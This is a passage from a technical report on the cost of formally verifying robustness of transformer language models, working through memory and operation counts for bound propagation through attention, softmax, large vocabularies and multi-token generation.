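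Other fields that use zonotopes face a more extreme version of this problem. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) deals with programs that monitor a stream of uncertain measurements while a system runs. Because new symbolic variables keep arriving, an exact representation could need unlimited memory, so the method limits the number of generators to a fixed maximum after every step. Müller and colleagues verify networks that apply one layer repeatedly until the result settles. Their CH-Zonotope has a constant size, which removes one factor of L from the complexity of multiplication. Their verifier was about 100 times faster than earlier ones on these networks, with a 25% higher certified accuracy. A reduced zonotope can therefore be precise enough to beat methods that use more computation, at least where repeated steps converge to a single point. A transformer's layers have different weights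 and do not converge in this way.

Boxing also has a problem that only becomes serious at large sizes. The method can replace any number of generators, but it adds up to one new generator for each activation, or 8.4 million in the large example model. These take little space as long as each belongs to a single activation, but the next attention layer spreads them over other positions. A dense matrix for them then takes 281 TB, the same as for 2,048 free embeddings.

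To stay at 137 GB, the verifier would have to keep only about 4,096 generators and store everything else as intervals. Every layer would then add millions of errors that cannot cancel. In a three-layer classifier, a cap might remove a modest share of the generators, but here it would leave only one in several thousand after the first layer. The small experiments don't show how loose the bounds would become.

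*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids the growth by computing the combined linear effect of all earlier layers at the original input, instead of carrying the set from layer to layer. It uses the resulting coefficients as generators, so the number of generators does not depend on depth. In a four-layer synthetic transformer with 32 input dimensions, this worked in all the multi-layer tests, while passing the sets through one layer after another failed in all of them. However, the method estimates the error of its linear approximation from 30 perturbed points, and the largest error could occur at a point that was not sampled, so the result is not a sound bound in the sense used here. A guaranteed limit on that error would again require bounds on the nonlinear steps in the earlier layers.

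### Backward bounds and the number of rows

Backward propagation starts with the quantity to be bounded and needs one row of coefficients for it. When the row reaches the boundary between two layers, it has one entry for each of the n × d activations there. For r quantities, the storage is

r × n × d

entries for one side. The number of perturbed coordinates does not appear, so a backward pass needs the same space whether one token varies or all of them.

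For a single margin, r is 1 and the row takes 34 MB in the large example model. Memory would not be a problem if the intermediate bounds were already known, but with thorough backward bounds, each intermediate bound needs its own row. Holding the rows for all 25 million feed-forward units in one layer at once would take 844 TB.

Forward propagation can be the better choice inside a transformer because it can require fewer coefficients. Bounding all n × d activations of a layer backward takes n² × d² coefficients, while forward bounds with one perturbed position take n × d². Shi and colleagues report the same reduction for the mixed method that used forward propagation through attention. The reduction disappears when all positions are perturbed.

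The rows are independent, however, so a verifier can process them in chunks. It substitutes the rows for 1,000 units back to the input, records the 1,000 resulting bounds and deletes the coefficients before starting the next chunk. A chunk of this size takes 34 GB. Chunking reduces memory use and adds hardly any arithmetic, but it takes longer because the chunks run one after another. The running time depends on the total number of operations, where an operation is one multiplication or addition.

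Substituting a row back through one layer costs about as much as running that layer on the text. The layer has 193 million weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition at each of 2,048 positions, which makes 7.9 × 10¹¹ operations. A row that starts in layer 20 goes back through 19 earlier layers, and the average over all 36 layers is 17.5. Each layer has 25 million rows, so there are 906 million in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives

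906 million × 17.5 × 7.9 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

operations for one input region. The calculation counts one of the two feed-forward vectors and one side of each bound, so including the others would multiply it by four. Causality would then halve it, as a row never involves positions after its own. Attention needs further rows. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, 10²².

A common estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, bounding one input region, which covers one text and its perturbations, takes as much computation as training the large example model on about 250 billion tokens. The Qwen3 technical report gives 36 trillion tokens for all of pretraining, so one region takes about 0.7% of the pretraining computation, and about 140 regions take as much as all of it. An ordinary run on the same text takes about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations,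 and bounding the region takes some 440 million times as many. A processor that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 145 days to bound one region.

Forward bounds need fewer operations than backward bounds. Each perturbed coordinate adds one column to the matrix, and carrying a column through the model takes about as much computation as one run. Perturbing all positions gives 8.4 million columns and 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftieth of the backward figure. The verifier can also process the columns in chunks, but less conveniently, because the range of an activation depends on all its coefficients. It can't relax a nonlinear step until it has processed every column up to that point, and if it can't store the columns, it has to recompute them from the input for each new step. Forward bounds are also looser, as the comparison by Shi and colleagues showed.

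### What chunks and early stopping have achieved

Processing rows in groups already works on large image networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a program that works out the structure of all the coefficient matrices once for each network architecture. Scepter uses this structure to find independent groups of neurons, so it can bound one group, keep the final ranges and release the large matrices before starting the next. In the cases that both programs completed, Scepter's peak memory was on average 2.6 times lower than that of Neuton, the system it builds on.

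Scepter ran DeepPoly, a widely used method based on backward substitution, on the image classifier VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000. Scepter's result shows that having several million neurons is not an obstacle in itself. But for 2,048 tokens, a single layer of the large example model computes about twice as many feed-forward units as VGG-16 has neurons.

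VGG-16's convolutions also save memory, because each neuron depends on a small window of neighbours and the same weights apply at every place in the image. The worked example in the Scepter paper has a convolution from seven values to five. Its 5 × 7 coefficient matrix has 15 entries that can be nonzero, and these repeat only three different weights. After the verifier combines it with a ReLU and a second convolution, the weights no longer repeat, but each row still covers only five of the seven inputs. In a transformer, each position can depend on the entire preceding text after one attention layer. Scepter's grouping would still apply, but most of the savings from zeros and repeated weights would be lost.

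A verifier can also shorten each backward pass by substituting back through a fixed number of layers, then using the ranges it already has for the activations there instead of continuing to the input. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), which describes Neuton, tests this on 32 networks. On some, the bounds stopped improving after a few layers or even immediately, and stopping at that point made verification up to 139 times faster with no loss of precision. Others needed the full pass, and how a network was trained did not predict whether it would.

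For the large example model, going back two layers instead of an average of 17.5 would reduce the number of operations by a factor of almost nine, to about 1.4 × 10²¹. It is uncertain whether the bounds would still be tight enough to be useful. Stopping early discards the cancellations between distant layers, and a transformer has many of these because each layer adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole model.

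### When only the last token varies

The figures are much smaller for one kind of specification. In a causal decoder no position depends on later ones, so if only the last token may vary, all the earlier positions keep their ordinary values in every layer. The verifier needs coefficients for the last position alone. This makes the matrix d × d, and the large example model needs

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 67 MB

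instead of 137 GB, however long the text is. (The attention scores still take space in proportion to the length.) Even an unreduced zonotope would be manageable. The feed-forward networks add 12,288 generators per layer and 442,368 over all 36 layers, and their coefficients at the last position take about 7.2 GB.

Attention also becomes easier to bound. The keys and values of the earlier positions are constants, so their scores are linear in the last position's query, and their contribution to the weighted sum is linear in the attention weights. Neither step needs relaxing for those positions. The products of two uncertain numbers that arise when the last position attends to itself still need relaxing, as do the softmax, the normalisation and the feed-forward units.

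The backward computation now has 1/2,048 as many rows, and each row is 1/2,048 as long. It takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which reduces the time on the same processor from 145 days to three seconds.

The saving depends on which tokens are free. If the only free token comes first, every later position depends on it and the matrix takes the full 137 GB. If it is in the middle, the matrix takes half that. When the last m tokens are free, the matrix has m² × d² entries. Ten free tokens then need 6.7 GB, and about 45 need as much as a single free token at the start.

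With exactly one free token, however, trying every token is a simpler way to get a proof. The vocabulary has 151,669 entries, and a program can compute the earlier positions once and reuse them. All the runs together take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly fewer than the backward bounds, and they give the exact answer for every real token. Bound propagation is then worthwhile only if the specification includes embeddings that belong to no token. With two free tokens there are 23 billion combinations, and trying them all takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, over 20,000 times as many as the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ needed for the bounds. Bound propagation would then save most of the computation, provided that its bounds were tight enough after 36 layers to prove the property.

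## Why does cost rise so fast with the length of the text?

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time, and its activations at each position depend only on the current token and the activations at the previous position. With attention, each position depends directly on every position it can attend to, so a verifier has to track a dependency for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues call this cross-position dependency.

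Suppose one token of a 32-token sentence can vary, and every position in the classifier attends to all 32 positions. In the first layer, each head computes 1,024 attention scores. The varying token's query is used in 32 of them and its key in 32, with one score in common, so 63 scores vary. Every position has at least one varying score, so all 32 outputs of the layer vary, and in the second layer all 1,024 scores per head vary. In a causal decoder, the change cannot reach earlier positions, but if the varying token is halfway through a long text, three quarters of the scores the model computes still vary from the second layer on.

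### One attention head under linear bounds

In the large example model, each of the 32 heads works with queries, keys and values of 128 numbers. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates of the first token's embedding may vary. Forward bounds pass through a head as follows.

1. **Queries, keys and values.** These are linear in the layer's input, so each entry gets a row of 4,096 coefficients without any new error.
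2. **Scores.** Each score is a sum of 128 products. The verifier replaces every product with a plane, substitutes the rows for the query and key entries, and adds up the results to get one row per score.
3. **Exponentials.** The row gives the score's range. Over that range, the verifier bounds the exponential by a chord above and a tangent below.
4. **Sum.** For each query, the verifier adds the rows of all the exponentials.
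5. **Division.** Multiplying each exponential by the bounded reciprocal of the sum gives one row per attention weight.
6. **Weighted sum.** Multiplying the weights by the values and adding up the products gives one row per output entry.

The table shows how much space the coefficients take for one head, counting either the lower or the upper bounds, but not both, and ignoring the causal mask. The small model has 256 free coordinates and heads of width 64.

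| Step | Rows per head | Small example model | Large example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × length × head width | 6.3 MB | 12.9 GB |
| Scores | length² | 1.0 MB | 69 GB |
| Exponentials | length² | 1.0 MB | 69 GB |
| Sum | length | 33 kB | 34 MB |
| Weights | length² | 1.0 MB | 69 GB |
| Output | length × head width | 2.1 MB | 4.3 GB |

The exponentials can overwrite the scores and the weights can overwrite the exponentials, so a verifier needs room for only one such table at a time. For all 32 heads, the table takes 2.2 TB per layer, or 1.1 TB after masking. The unmasked table is 16 times the size of the 137 GB matrix that the verifier passes between layers. In the small model, it is only half the size of that matrix. The ratio of table to matrix is the length of the text divided by the width of a head, so the experiments on short sentences never reached lengths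 at which the scores take up most of the memory. At the model's full 40,960 positions, the unmasked table would take 880 TB.

Longer texts also make the softmax harder to bound tightly. Softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, so the lower bound on that sum must stay positive. Shi and colleagues ensure this by bounding each exponential from below with a tangent line that touches the curve less than 1 above the lower end of the score's range. For a score in [0, 4], the tangent touches the curve just below 1. At a score of 4, it gives a lower bound of about 11, while the exponential is about 55.

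Their rules also leave out the constraint that attention weights add up to one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But because the weights add up to one, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, the second is at most 0.3. The first is therefore larger than the second by at least 0.2.

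Another improvement is to work with differences between scores. Wei and colleagues write each weight as 1 divided by a sum of exponentials of these differences, a form that DeepT also uses. Suppose two scores are 5 + ε and 4 + ε, with the same ε in [−1, 1]. If the scores are bounded separately, the first weight could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.95, but their difference is always 1, so the weight is always 0.73. But every weight now has its own sum, so a head has about length³ exponentials to bound instead of length². That is 31,744 for a 32-token sentence, which is manageable, but 8.6 billion for 2,048 tokens.

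### Going forward through attention

Thorough backward bounds are even more sensitive to length. Shi and colleagues divide the network into m sub-layers, each of which is a linear map, a nonlinear function or an attention step. To bound one position of one sub-layer, a backward pass needs a coefficient matrix for every position of every earlier sub-layer. There are about m² pairs of sub-layers and n² pairs of positions, so the number of matrices grows in proportion to m²n².

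Only attention mixes positions, so the mixed method never substitutes backward through it. Instead, it computes forward bounds for each attention layer, which express the layer's output directly in terms of the perturbed embeddings. A backward pass from a later sub-layer stops at the nearest attention layer and inserts those bounds. This leaves O(mn) forward matrices and O(m²n) backward ones, n times fewer than before.

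The models in their comparison had hidden sizes cut by 75% because the fully backward method was too expensive at full size. The pattern already seen on Yelp with the Euclidean norm also holds on SST and with the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to an embedding's entries. These are the ℓ₁ results:

| Method | Yelp: average radius | Yelp: time | SST: average radius | SST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
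| Fully backward | 3.737 | 141.4 s | 1.961 | 177.6 s |
| Mixed | 3.729 | 24.0 s | 1.961 | 26.5 s |
| Fully forward | 2.173 | 12.6 s | 1.592 | 13.7 s |

The mixed method was six to seven times faster than the fully backward one. This speedup is much smaller than the 32-fold reduction in matrices for the longest sentences, presumably because most sentences were shorter and a GPU handles many small matrices at once.

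Forward bounds are looser because they replace a nonlinear step with lines before accounting for how later layers use its output. Let r be the ReLU of an input in [−1, 1], and suppose a later layer subtracts r from itself. A backward pass adds the coefficients +1 and −1 on r and gets exactly zero. A forward pass has already replaced r with a lower and an upper line, and subtracting one from the other can give a range as wide as [−1, 1]. The mixed method loses such cancellations only across attention layers. This reduced the radius by at most 0.2% here, but nobody has measured the loss over 36 attention layers.

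In the large model, the mixed method would avoid a lot of work. Thorough backward bounds need a row for each of the 67 million unmasked scores in a layer, on top of the 25 million rows for the feed-forward units. By the same estimate as before, the score rows would add about 3 × 10²² operations. The number of score rows grows with the square of the text's length, and the work for each row grows at least in proportion to the length, so the total work for these rows grows at least with the cube of the length.

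The O(m²n) figure assumes that few positions vary, and it counts matrices as if they were all of similar size. But the score matrix at one position has a row for every head and key. The small model has 128 such rows and 256 activations per position, while the large one has 65,536 rows and 4,096 activations. So although the number of forward matrices grows in proportion to the length, the space for the scores still grows with the square of the length.

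### When every position varies

If every position may vary, the number of free coordinates also grows with the length of the text, which raises the exponent by one. The figures below are for the large example model, again for one side of the bounds and before masking.

| Free tokens | Score table per layer | Effect of doubling the text |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 1.1 GB | 2 times larger |
| Only the first | 2.2 TB | 4 times larger |
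| All 2,048 | 4,500 TB | 8 times larger |

The causal mask halves the middle figure. It reduces the bottom one to a third, because early scores also depend on fewer coordinates. Neither change affects the exponent.

Capping the number of generators slows this growth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* lets all tokens vary together but keeps only 128 shared generators and one remainder per token, so the cost grows with the square of the length instead of the cube. The largest model tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. The 128 generators were 1.6% of the 8,192 input coordinates, which at the model's width of 1,024 implies texts of only eight tokens. Even at that length, each sample took about 2,700 seconds. The method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%, and the certificates beyond the first layer depend on the sampled error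 estimate described earlier. For 2,048 tokens in the large example model, 128 generators would be 0.0015% of the coordinates.

### Computing attention in blocks

An ordinary run also has a score table, but without the coefficients. In 4-byte numbers, the table would take 537 MB per layer for 2,048 tokens and 215 GB per layer for 40,960 tokens. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) points out that writing the scores and weights to the GPU's main memory is slow, and that the model doesn't use them after computing the output.

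FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm, never writes the table of scores to main memory. It loads a block of queries and keys into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes their scores, updates running totals and discards the scores. Suppose a query has scores of 0 and ln 3 with two keys, whose values are 4 and 8. After the first key, the sum of the exponentials is 1 and the weighted sum of the values is 4. The second exponential is 3, so the totals become 1 + 3 = 4 and 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, and the output is 28/4 = 7. To prevent overflow, the program subtracts the highest score so far from each score before taking the exponential, and rescales the totals whenever it finds a higher one. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), this makes attention two to four times faster than optimised versions that store the table, with no approximation.

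A verifier can similarly avoid storing the 2.2 TB symbolic table by processing one query at a time, because the bounds for one query don't depend on any other query's scores. In one head, the score rows for a single query take 34 MB, and the verifier can delete them as soon as it has the output row. This doesn't loosen any bound or repeat any work.

Smaller blocks need two passes over the keys, because the verifier can't bound the reciprocal until it has a range for the complete sum:

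1. For each block of keys, build the score rows from the stored query and key rows, bound the exponentials, add them to the sum and discard the block.
2. After the last block, compute the range of the sum and draw the lines for its reciprocal.
3. Build each block's rows again, turn them into weights, multiply them by the values and add the results to the output.

Under bounds, the verifier may be unable to compute the running maximum because it may not know which score is highest. It can use the highest score on the original text instead, since subtracting any constant from all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. Repeating the work also takes relatively little computation at this length. Building all the unmasked score rows in a layer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 4% of what it takes to carry 4,096 columns through the layer's weights. At 40,960 tokens, that figure would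 be nearly 90%.

The tuned product rules fit this scheme less well. The verifier of Huang and colleagues adjusts how it blends the two planes for each product. It finds these parameters by optimisation and can't recompute them, so it has to store them. Before masking, a layer of the large model has 17 billion products between queries and keys, so a single 4-byte parameter for each takes 69 GB. The verifier could use one parameter for a whole block, but its bounds would be somewhat looser.

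A literature search found no verifier that computes attention in blocks under symbolic bounds. Researchers had little reason to try, because published experiments used sentences so short that the whole table fits in memory. The mathematics doesn't seem to be the obstacle, but a fast version would need new GPU code. An ordinary block of 64 × 64 scores takes 16 kB, but with 4,096 coefficients per score it takes 67 MB and no longer fits in the fast memory of a GPU core. Computing in blocks also would not reduce the memory needed between layers (137 GB) or when all tokens vary (281 TB).

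The allowance for rounding would also have to match the program. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) notes that FlashAttention programs commonly rescale the scores to use the hardware's base-two exponential, which changes the rounding errors.

### Attention as a recursion

The division can disappear altogether. Alexandridis, Titopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *FLASH-D*, rewrite FlashAttention so that the output after i keys is

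oᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)oᵢ₋₁ + wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value at position i and wᵢ is the share of the i-th exponential in the sum of the first i. They compute this share from the scores sᵢ and sᵢ₋₁ as

wᵢ = σ(sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁ + ln wᵢ₋₁),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function and w₁ = 1. In the example above, w₂ is σ(ln 3) = 3/4, and the output is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8 = 7 again.

Alexandridis and colleagues designed this for cheaper chips, but it is also attractive for verification because the weights add up to one by construction. But 2,048 keys require a chain of 2,047 nonlinear steps, and errors carry over from each step to the next.

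ARC-Tran, the verifier introduced in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, uses the same recursion in different notation. It keeps gᵢ, the logarithm of the sum of the first i exponentials, and computes the share as σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁). Since ln wᵢ₋₁ equals sᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ₋₁, the two formulas agree.

ARC-Tran uses interval bounds, so equivalent formulas for the same step can give different bounds. Suppose the old output is in [3, 5], the new value is 8 and the share is in [0.5, 0.75]. Adding the share of the difference between the two values to the old output gives [4.5, 8.75]. Subtracting the remaining share of that difference from the new value gives [5.5, 7.25], which is exact here because the only uncertain numbers, the old output and the share, each occur once. ARC-Tran computes both intervals and keeps their intersection.

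### When the length itself varies

ARC-Tran is designed to handle edits that change the length of a text. Its specification lists string transformations, such as deleting "to" or "the", duplicating a word, or substituting a synonym, and sets a maximum number of uses for each.

In the phrase "to the", the word "the" has the embedding t₂ + p₂, where t₂ represents the word and p₂ its position. If an edit deletes "to", "the" moves to the first position and its embedding should be t₂ + p₁. ARC-Tran therefore keeps word and position embeddings separate and combines token j with position i only when an edit can move j to i.

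It builds on ARC, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks. ARC groups edited texts by their length so far in tokens, the number of original tokens used up and the transformations applied. It computes one interval for each group from the groups one step earlier, so it doesn't have to list all the texts. This works because a recurrent network's next state depends only on the previous state and the next token.

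Ordinary attention needs all the earlier keys and values. Storing intervals for them uses more memory and allows values from different texts to be combined. For example, if the text is "A B", with synonyms "a" for "A" and "b" for "B", and the specification allows exactly one substitution, the possible texts are "a B" and "A b". Separate intervals for the two positions also admit "a b", which has two substitutions. The recursion avoids this by summarising the earlier positions in a running state, as a recurrent network does.

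The test model had one layer, two heads and no layer normalisation, and classified SST sentences. The specification allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. The worst-case accuracy in the table counts a sentence as correct only if the model classifies every edited version correctly, which the researchers checked by running the model on all of them.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Accuracy ARC-Tran could prove |
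|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Data augmentation | 80.5% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| HotFlip (adversarial examples) | 79.8% | 71.2% | 14.2% |
| ARC-Tran bounds | 79.2% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

For the normally trained model, ARC-Tran could prove robustness for only a seventh of the sentences that were robust. For the model trained with ARC-Tran's bounds, it could prove robustness for 89% of them. Much of the success therefore comes from training the model to suit the verifier, which is not an option for a language model that already exists. The experiment included no deletions, and the only insertions were duplications.

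The equivalence also covers only one layer. In a second layer, the keys and values are computed from the first layer's attention outputs, so each depends on all the preceding text rather than on a single token. The recursion also runs one step at a time, which the paper names as a drawback because GPUs compute ordinary attention much faster as matrix products.

When the proof only has to cover a few edits, running the model on every edited text is again simpler. A text of 2,048 tokens can have one token deleted in 2,048 ways. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, running the large example model on all of them would take about a minute, and running it on all 2.1 million pairs of deletions would take 16 hours. Inserting any one token at any point gives about 311 million cases, which would take 100 days, or about half that if the program reused its results for the unchanged beginning of each text.

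## What does a vocabulary-sized output add?

The small example model has two output scores, so a single margin decides its label. To prove that a text generator always ranks the same next token first, a verifier has to show that this token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. That takes V − 1 margins for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 151,668 for the large example model. This model's output matrix also has 267 extra rows. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the previous generation of the same family, attributes such rows to the needs of distributed training. If the program that picks tokens doesn't exclude them, the proof must cover them too.

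### The cost of 151,668 margins

The logits are a linear function of the final vector at the last position. The backward row for a margin therefore starts as the expected token's row of the output matrix minus the competitor's row, which gives 4,096 coefficients. All the rows together take

151,668 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 2.5 GB

while they concern only the last position. Going back through the last attention layer spreads each row over 2,048 positions, and the total rises to about 5.1 TB. The small example model needs one row of 33 kB.

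As before, processing the rows in chunks reduces the memory needed but not the computation. Each row takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the model, so all the rows together take 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 72 minutes at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Forward propagation handles a large vocabulary much better. The bounds at the last position already express its final vector in terms of the k varying coordinates, so the logits add only V × k coefficients. With one free token, these coefficients take 2.5 GB, and the verifier can delete each row as soon as it has computed the range. As with attention scores, the verifier should subtract one logit from the other before it computes a range.

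The table gives the number of operations for the large example model. As before, the counts include one side of the bounds and only the work for the weights. The thorough intermediate bounds cover only the feed-forward units.

| Free tokens | Thorough intermediate bounds | Backward rows for all margins | Forward bounds up to the last layer | Margins from forward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10¹³ | 5.1 × 10¹² |
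| Only the first | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10¹² |
| All 2,048 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |

If the verifier computes thorough intermediate bounds for a long text, the vocabulary's 151,668 rows add only about 0.03% to a calculation that already has 906 million rows. If it uses forward bounds for the intermediate steps and only the first token varies, backward rows for the margins would take 37 times as much work as everything before them. Vocabulary size therefore adds substantial work mainly when the verifier has reduced the work elsewhere.

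### Getting by with fewer rows

A proof can use a different method for each competitor, so the verifier can start with the method that needs the least compute. Most tokens are implausible continuations of any text, and their logits may be so low that rough bounds can rule them out. If forward bounds leave 200 competitors undecided, computing backward rows for those takes 6.8 GB and about six seconds. Plain intervals would need even less compute, but after 36 layers they would probably be too wide to rule out anything.

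One row can also cover a group of tokens with similar output vectors. In the large example model, the final normalisation divides a vector of 4,096 entries by its root mean square, so the result has length at most √4,096 = 64. The learned scale factors that follow can be merged into the output matrix. If every output vector in a group lies within a distance δ of the group's centre, no logit in the group can exceed the centre's score by more than 64δ. The verifier then bounds one margin against the centre and subtracts 64δ. Whether this helps depends on how tightly the output vectors cluster, which a developer could measure without any verification.

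A weaker property may need fewer margins from the start. To show that none of 50 forbidden tokens can rank first, we only need to find one permitted token that scores higher than all 50. That token doesn't have to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary.

### Loss fusion

Xu and colleagues found a way to replace all the margins with a single quantity. They were training image classifiers to have tight bounds, which requires an upper limit on the training loss over a whole set of inputs. For the correct class y, with a margin gᵢ over each class i, the usual cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of

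S = e^(−g₁) + e^(−g₂) + … + e^(−g_K).

The term for y itself is e⁰ = 1. Earlier methods found a lower bound for every margin and inserted those bounds into this formula, so with K classes they cost about K times as much as an ordinary run. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output, which removes the factor K:

1. Compute a range for each margin by a cheap method, such as intervals.
2. Over that range, bound each exponential from above by a chord.
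3. Add up the chords, which gives one linear expression in the logits.
4. Carry that single row back to the input.

The resulting bound can be tighter as well as faster to compute. Suppose two competitors' logits differ from the correct one by ε and −ε, with ε in [−1, 1]. Bounding each margin separately allows both competitors to lead by 1, so S could be as large as 1 + 2e ≈ 6.44. The chords that bound the two exponentials from above are 1.54 + 1.18ε and 1.54 − 1.18ε. When the verifier adds them to the correct logit's contribution of 1, ε cancels and the bound is 4.09, the true maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser if both methods start from the same margin ranges. That condition matters because the older method can use its extra computation to find tighter ranges.

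For a ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fusion reduced the time for one pass through the training data from 133 to 56 seconds and the memory from 43.7 to 18.6 GB. Ordinary training took 15 seconds and used 4.7 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the unfused method ran out of memory on all four networks, while the fused method took about three to five times as long as ordinary training. In the largest test, with 1,000 classes, the network classified 16.2% of the images correctly and was proved robust on 8.7%.

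The saving in rows would carry over to 151,669 tokens. One fused row takes 34 MB instead of 5.1 TB, and the preliminary ranges take little compute if they come from forward bounds. But S is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and a proof based on S that the expected token wins would need to show that S stays below 2. The competitors' terms then add up to less than 1, so each is less than 1 and every margin is positive. If all competitors trail by the same amount, that amount must exceed the logarithm of their number, which is 2.2 for ten classes, 6.9 for 1,000 classes and 11.9 for the large example model. A token that always wins with a probability of 30% would fail this test, because S is the reciprocal of the probability, or about 3.3.

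Multiplying all the margins by a constant β before taking the exponentials avoids this. A sum below 1 over the competitors still proves that the token wins, and with β = 12, a lead of 1 over every competitor is enough to keep the sum below 1. But β also widens the range of each exponent, and chords are poor bounds over wide ranges. This can be a problem even with β = 1. Suppose a competitor trails by 15 on the original text, but its range extends from trailing by 20 to leading by 5. At the original text, the chord bounds its exponential by about 30, when the true value is 0.0000003. One such loose bound could push the sum above 1 even if the bounds for all the other competitors are tight.

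The most promising use is therefore to rule out the weakest competitors with forward bounds, give each of the closest few its own row, and cover the rest with a fused row. This is a suggestion based on the arithmetic, and it still depends on tight bounds inside the model, which Xu and colleagues obtained through training.

### Bounds on a token's probability

Some specifications concern probabilities rather than ranks. Wei and colleagues point out that verification research has mostly dealt with the scores before the softmax and much less with the probabilities after it. The probability of token t is 1/S, with the margins in S now taken relative to t. Their simplest bounds use only a range for each competitor's logit minus the logit of t. Putting the upper ends of these ranges into S gives a lower bound on the probability, and the lower ends give an upper bound.

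If the differences for two competitors lie in [−3, −1] and [−4, −2], the lower bound is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.67 and the upper bound is 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.94. A fused row can improve on the lower bound because it keeps the dependencies between competitors.

With a large vocabulary, it is much easier to prove that a token t is unlikely than that it is likely. A lower bound on its probability has to account for every competitor. If the bounds show only that each of the 151,668 competitors has a logit at least 10 below t's, their exponentials relative to t's could add up to 6.9, and the lower bound would be only 0.13. An upper bound can ignore any number of competitors, because leaving out positive terms makes S smaller and the bound larger, so it remains valid. Showing that one other token's logit always exceeds t's by at least 7 proves that t has a probability below 0.1%, and this takes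 only one backward row, however large the vocabulary is.

### Feeding the token back

To get the next embedding from the logits, the model picks the token with the highest score (an argmax) and looks up its embedding in a table. As with expert routing, the result can jump when the top two scores are nearly equal.

If the verifier has proved that the chosen token is the same for every input in the set, the new embedding is a constant and no precision is lost. The activations at the new position still vary, because attention draws on the perturbed part of the prompt.

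A proof of this kind can cover a whole answer in one pass. The verifier runs the model on the original prompt, appends the answer to the prompt and bounds all positions together. It then checks that each token of the answer has positive margins at the position that predicts it. If all these checks succeed, the first generated token is always the expected one, so the second is generated from the text that the verifier assumed, and so on to the end. To cover where the model stops, the checks must include the token that ends the answer.

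For a 500-token answer to a 2,048-token prompt, this requires 75.8 million margins. Propagating a separate row backward for each margin would take about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 31 days on the processor used earlier. With one free token, computing forward bounds for the whole text takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and computing the margins adds less than 2% to that.

The harder problem is that every check has to succeed. A text generator often gives two acceptable next words similar scores, and a small perturbation can swap their order. The property is then false, so even tighter bounds could not prove it.

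*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) examines the same dependence when an attacker alters the training data. It notes that changing one token affects the distribution of all later tokens, and it defines stability as no token changing. Its guarantees come from votes among an ensemble of models instead of bounds on activations. In this setting too, a certificate for a sequence gives tight bounds but takes a long time to compute.

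### When the choice is undecided

If several tokens could rank first, a sound verifier has to follow each of them. In the worst case, there are V^T continuations after T steps. For the large example model, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁵ after three steps.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and the perturbation is one number x in [−1, 1]. The model's logits are as follows.

| Text so far | A | B | C |
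|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 + x | 0.5 | −1 |
| Prompt, A | 0.8 + x | 0 | −2 |
| Prompt, B | −1 | 0 | 0.7 + x |

With three tokens, A, B and C, two steps could give nine answers. At the first step, A's logit ranges over [0, 2], so A or B could be chosen but C could not. If the first token is A, A's logit at the second step ranges over [−0.2, 1.8], so A and B both look possible again. If the first token is B, the possible second tokens are B and C. The verifier is left with four answers, AA, AB, BB and BC.

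AB can't occur, because the model picks A at the first step only if x is at least −0.5, and for those values A's next logit is at least 0.3. Each branch should therefore keep the condition on the input that led to it, which leaves three answers. In a real model the verifier has only bounds on the logits, but a linear upper bound on A's margin over B still gives a sound condition, since A can be picked only where that bound is not negative. Branch-and-bound verifiers already use such conditions. In the framework that Vorobyov and Ilyushin build on, β-CROWN uses extra multipliers to include the sign conditions from split ReLUs in the backward pass. The condition that a token was picked could probably be added in the same way.

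The number of branches depends on how often the choice is undecided. With two candidates at every step, 20 steps produce about a million branches. If only ten of an answer's 500 positions are undecided along any path, with two candidates each, there are 1,024 branches. Branches share the bounds for the text before they separate, but each needs its own calculation after that point.

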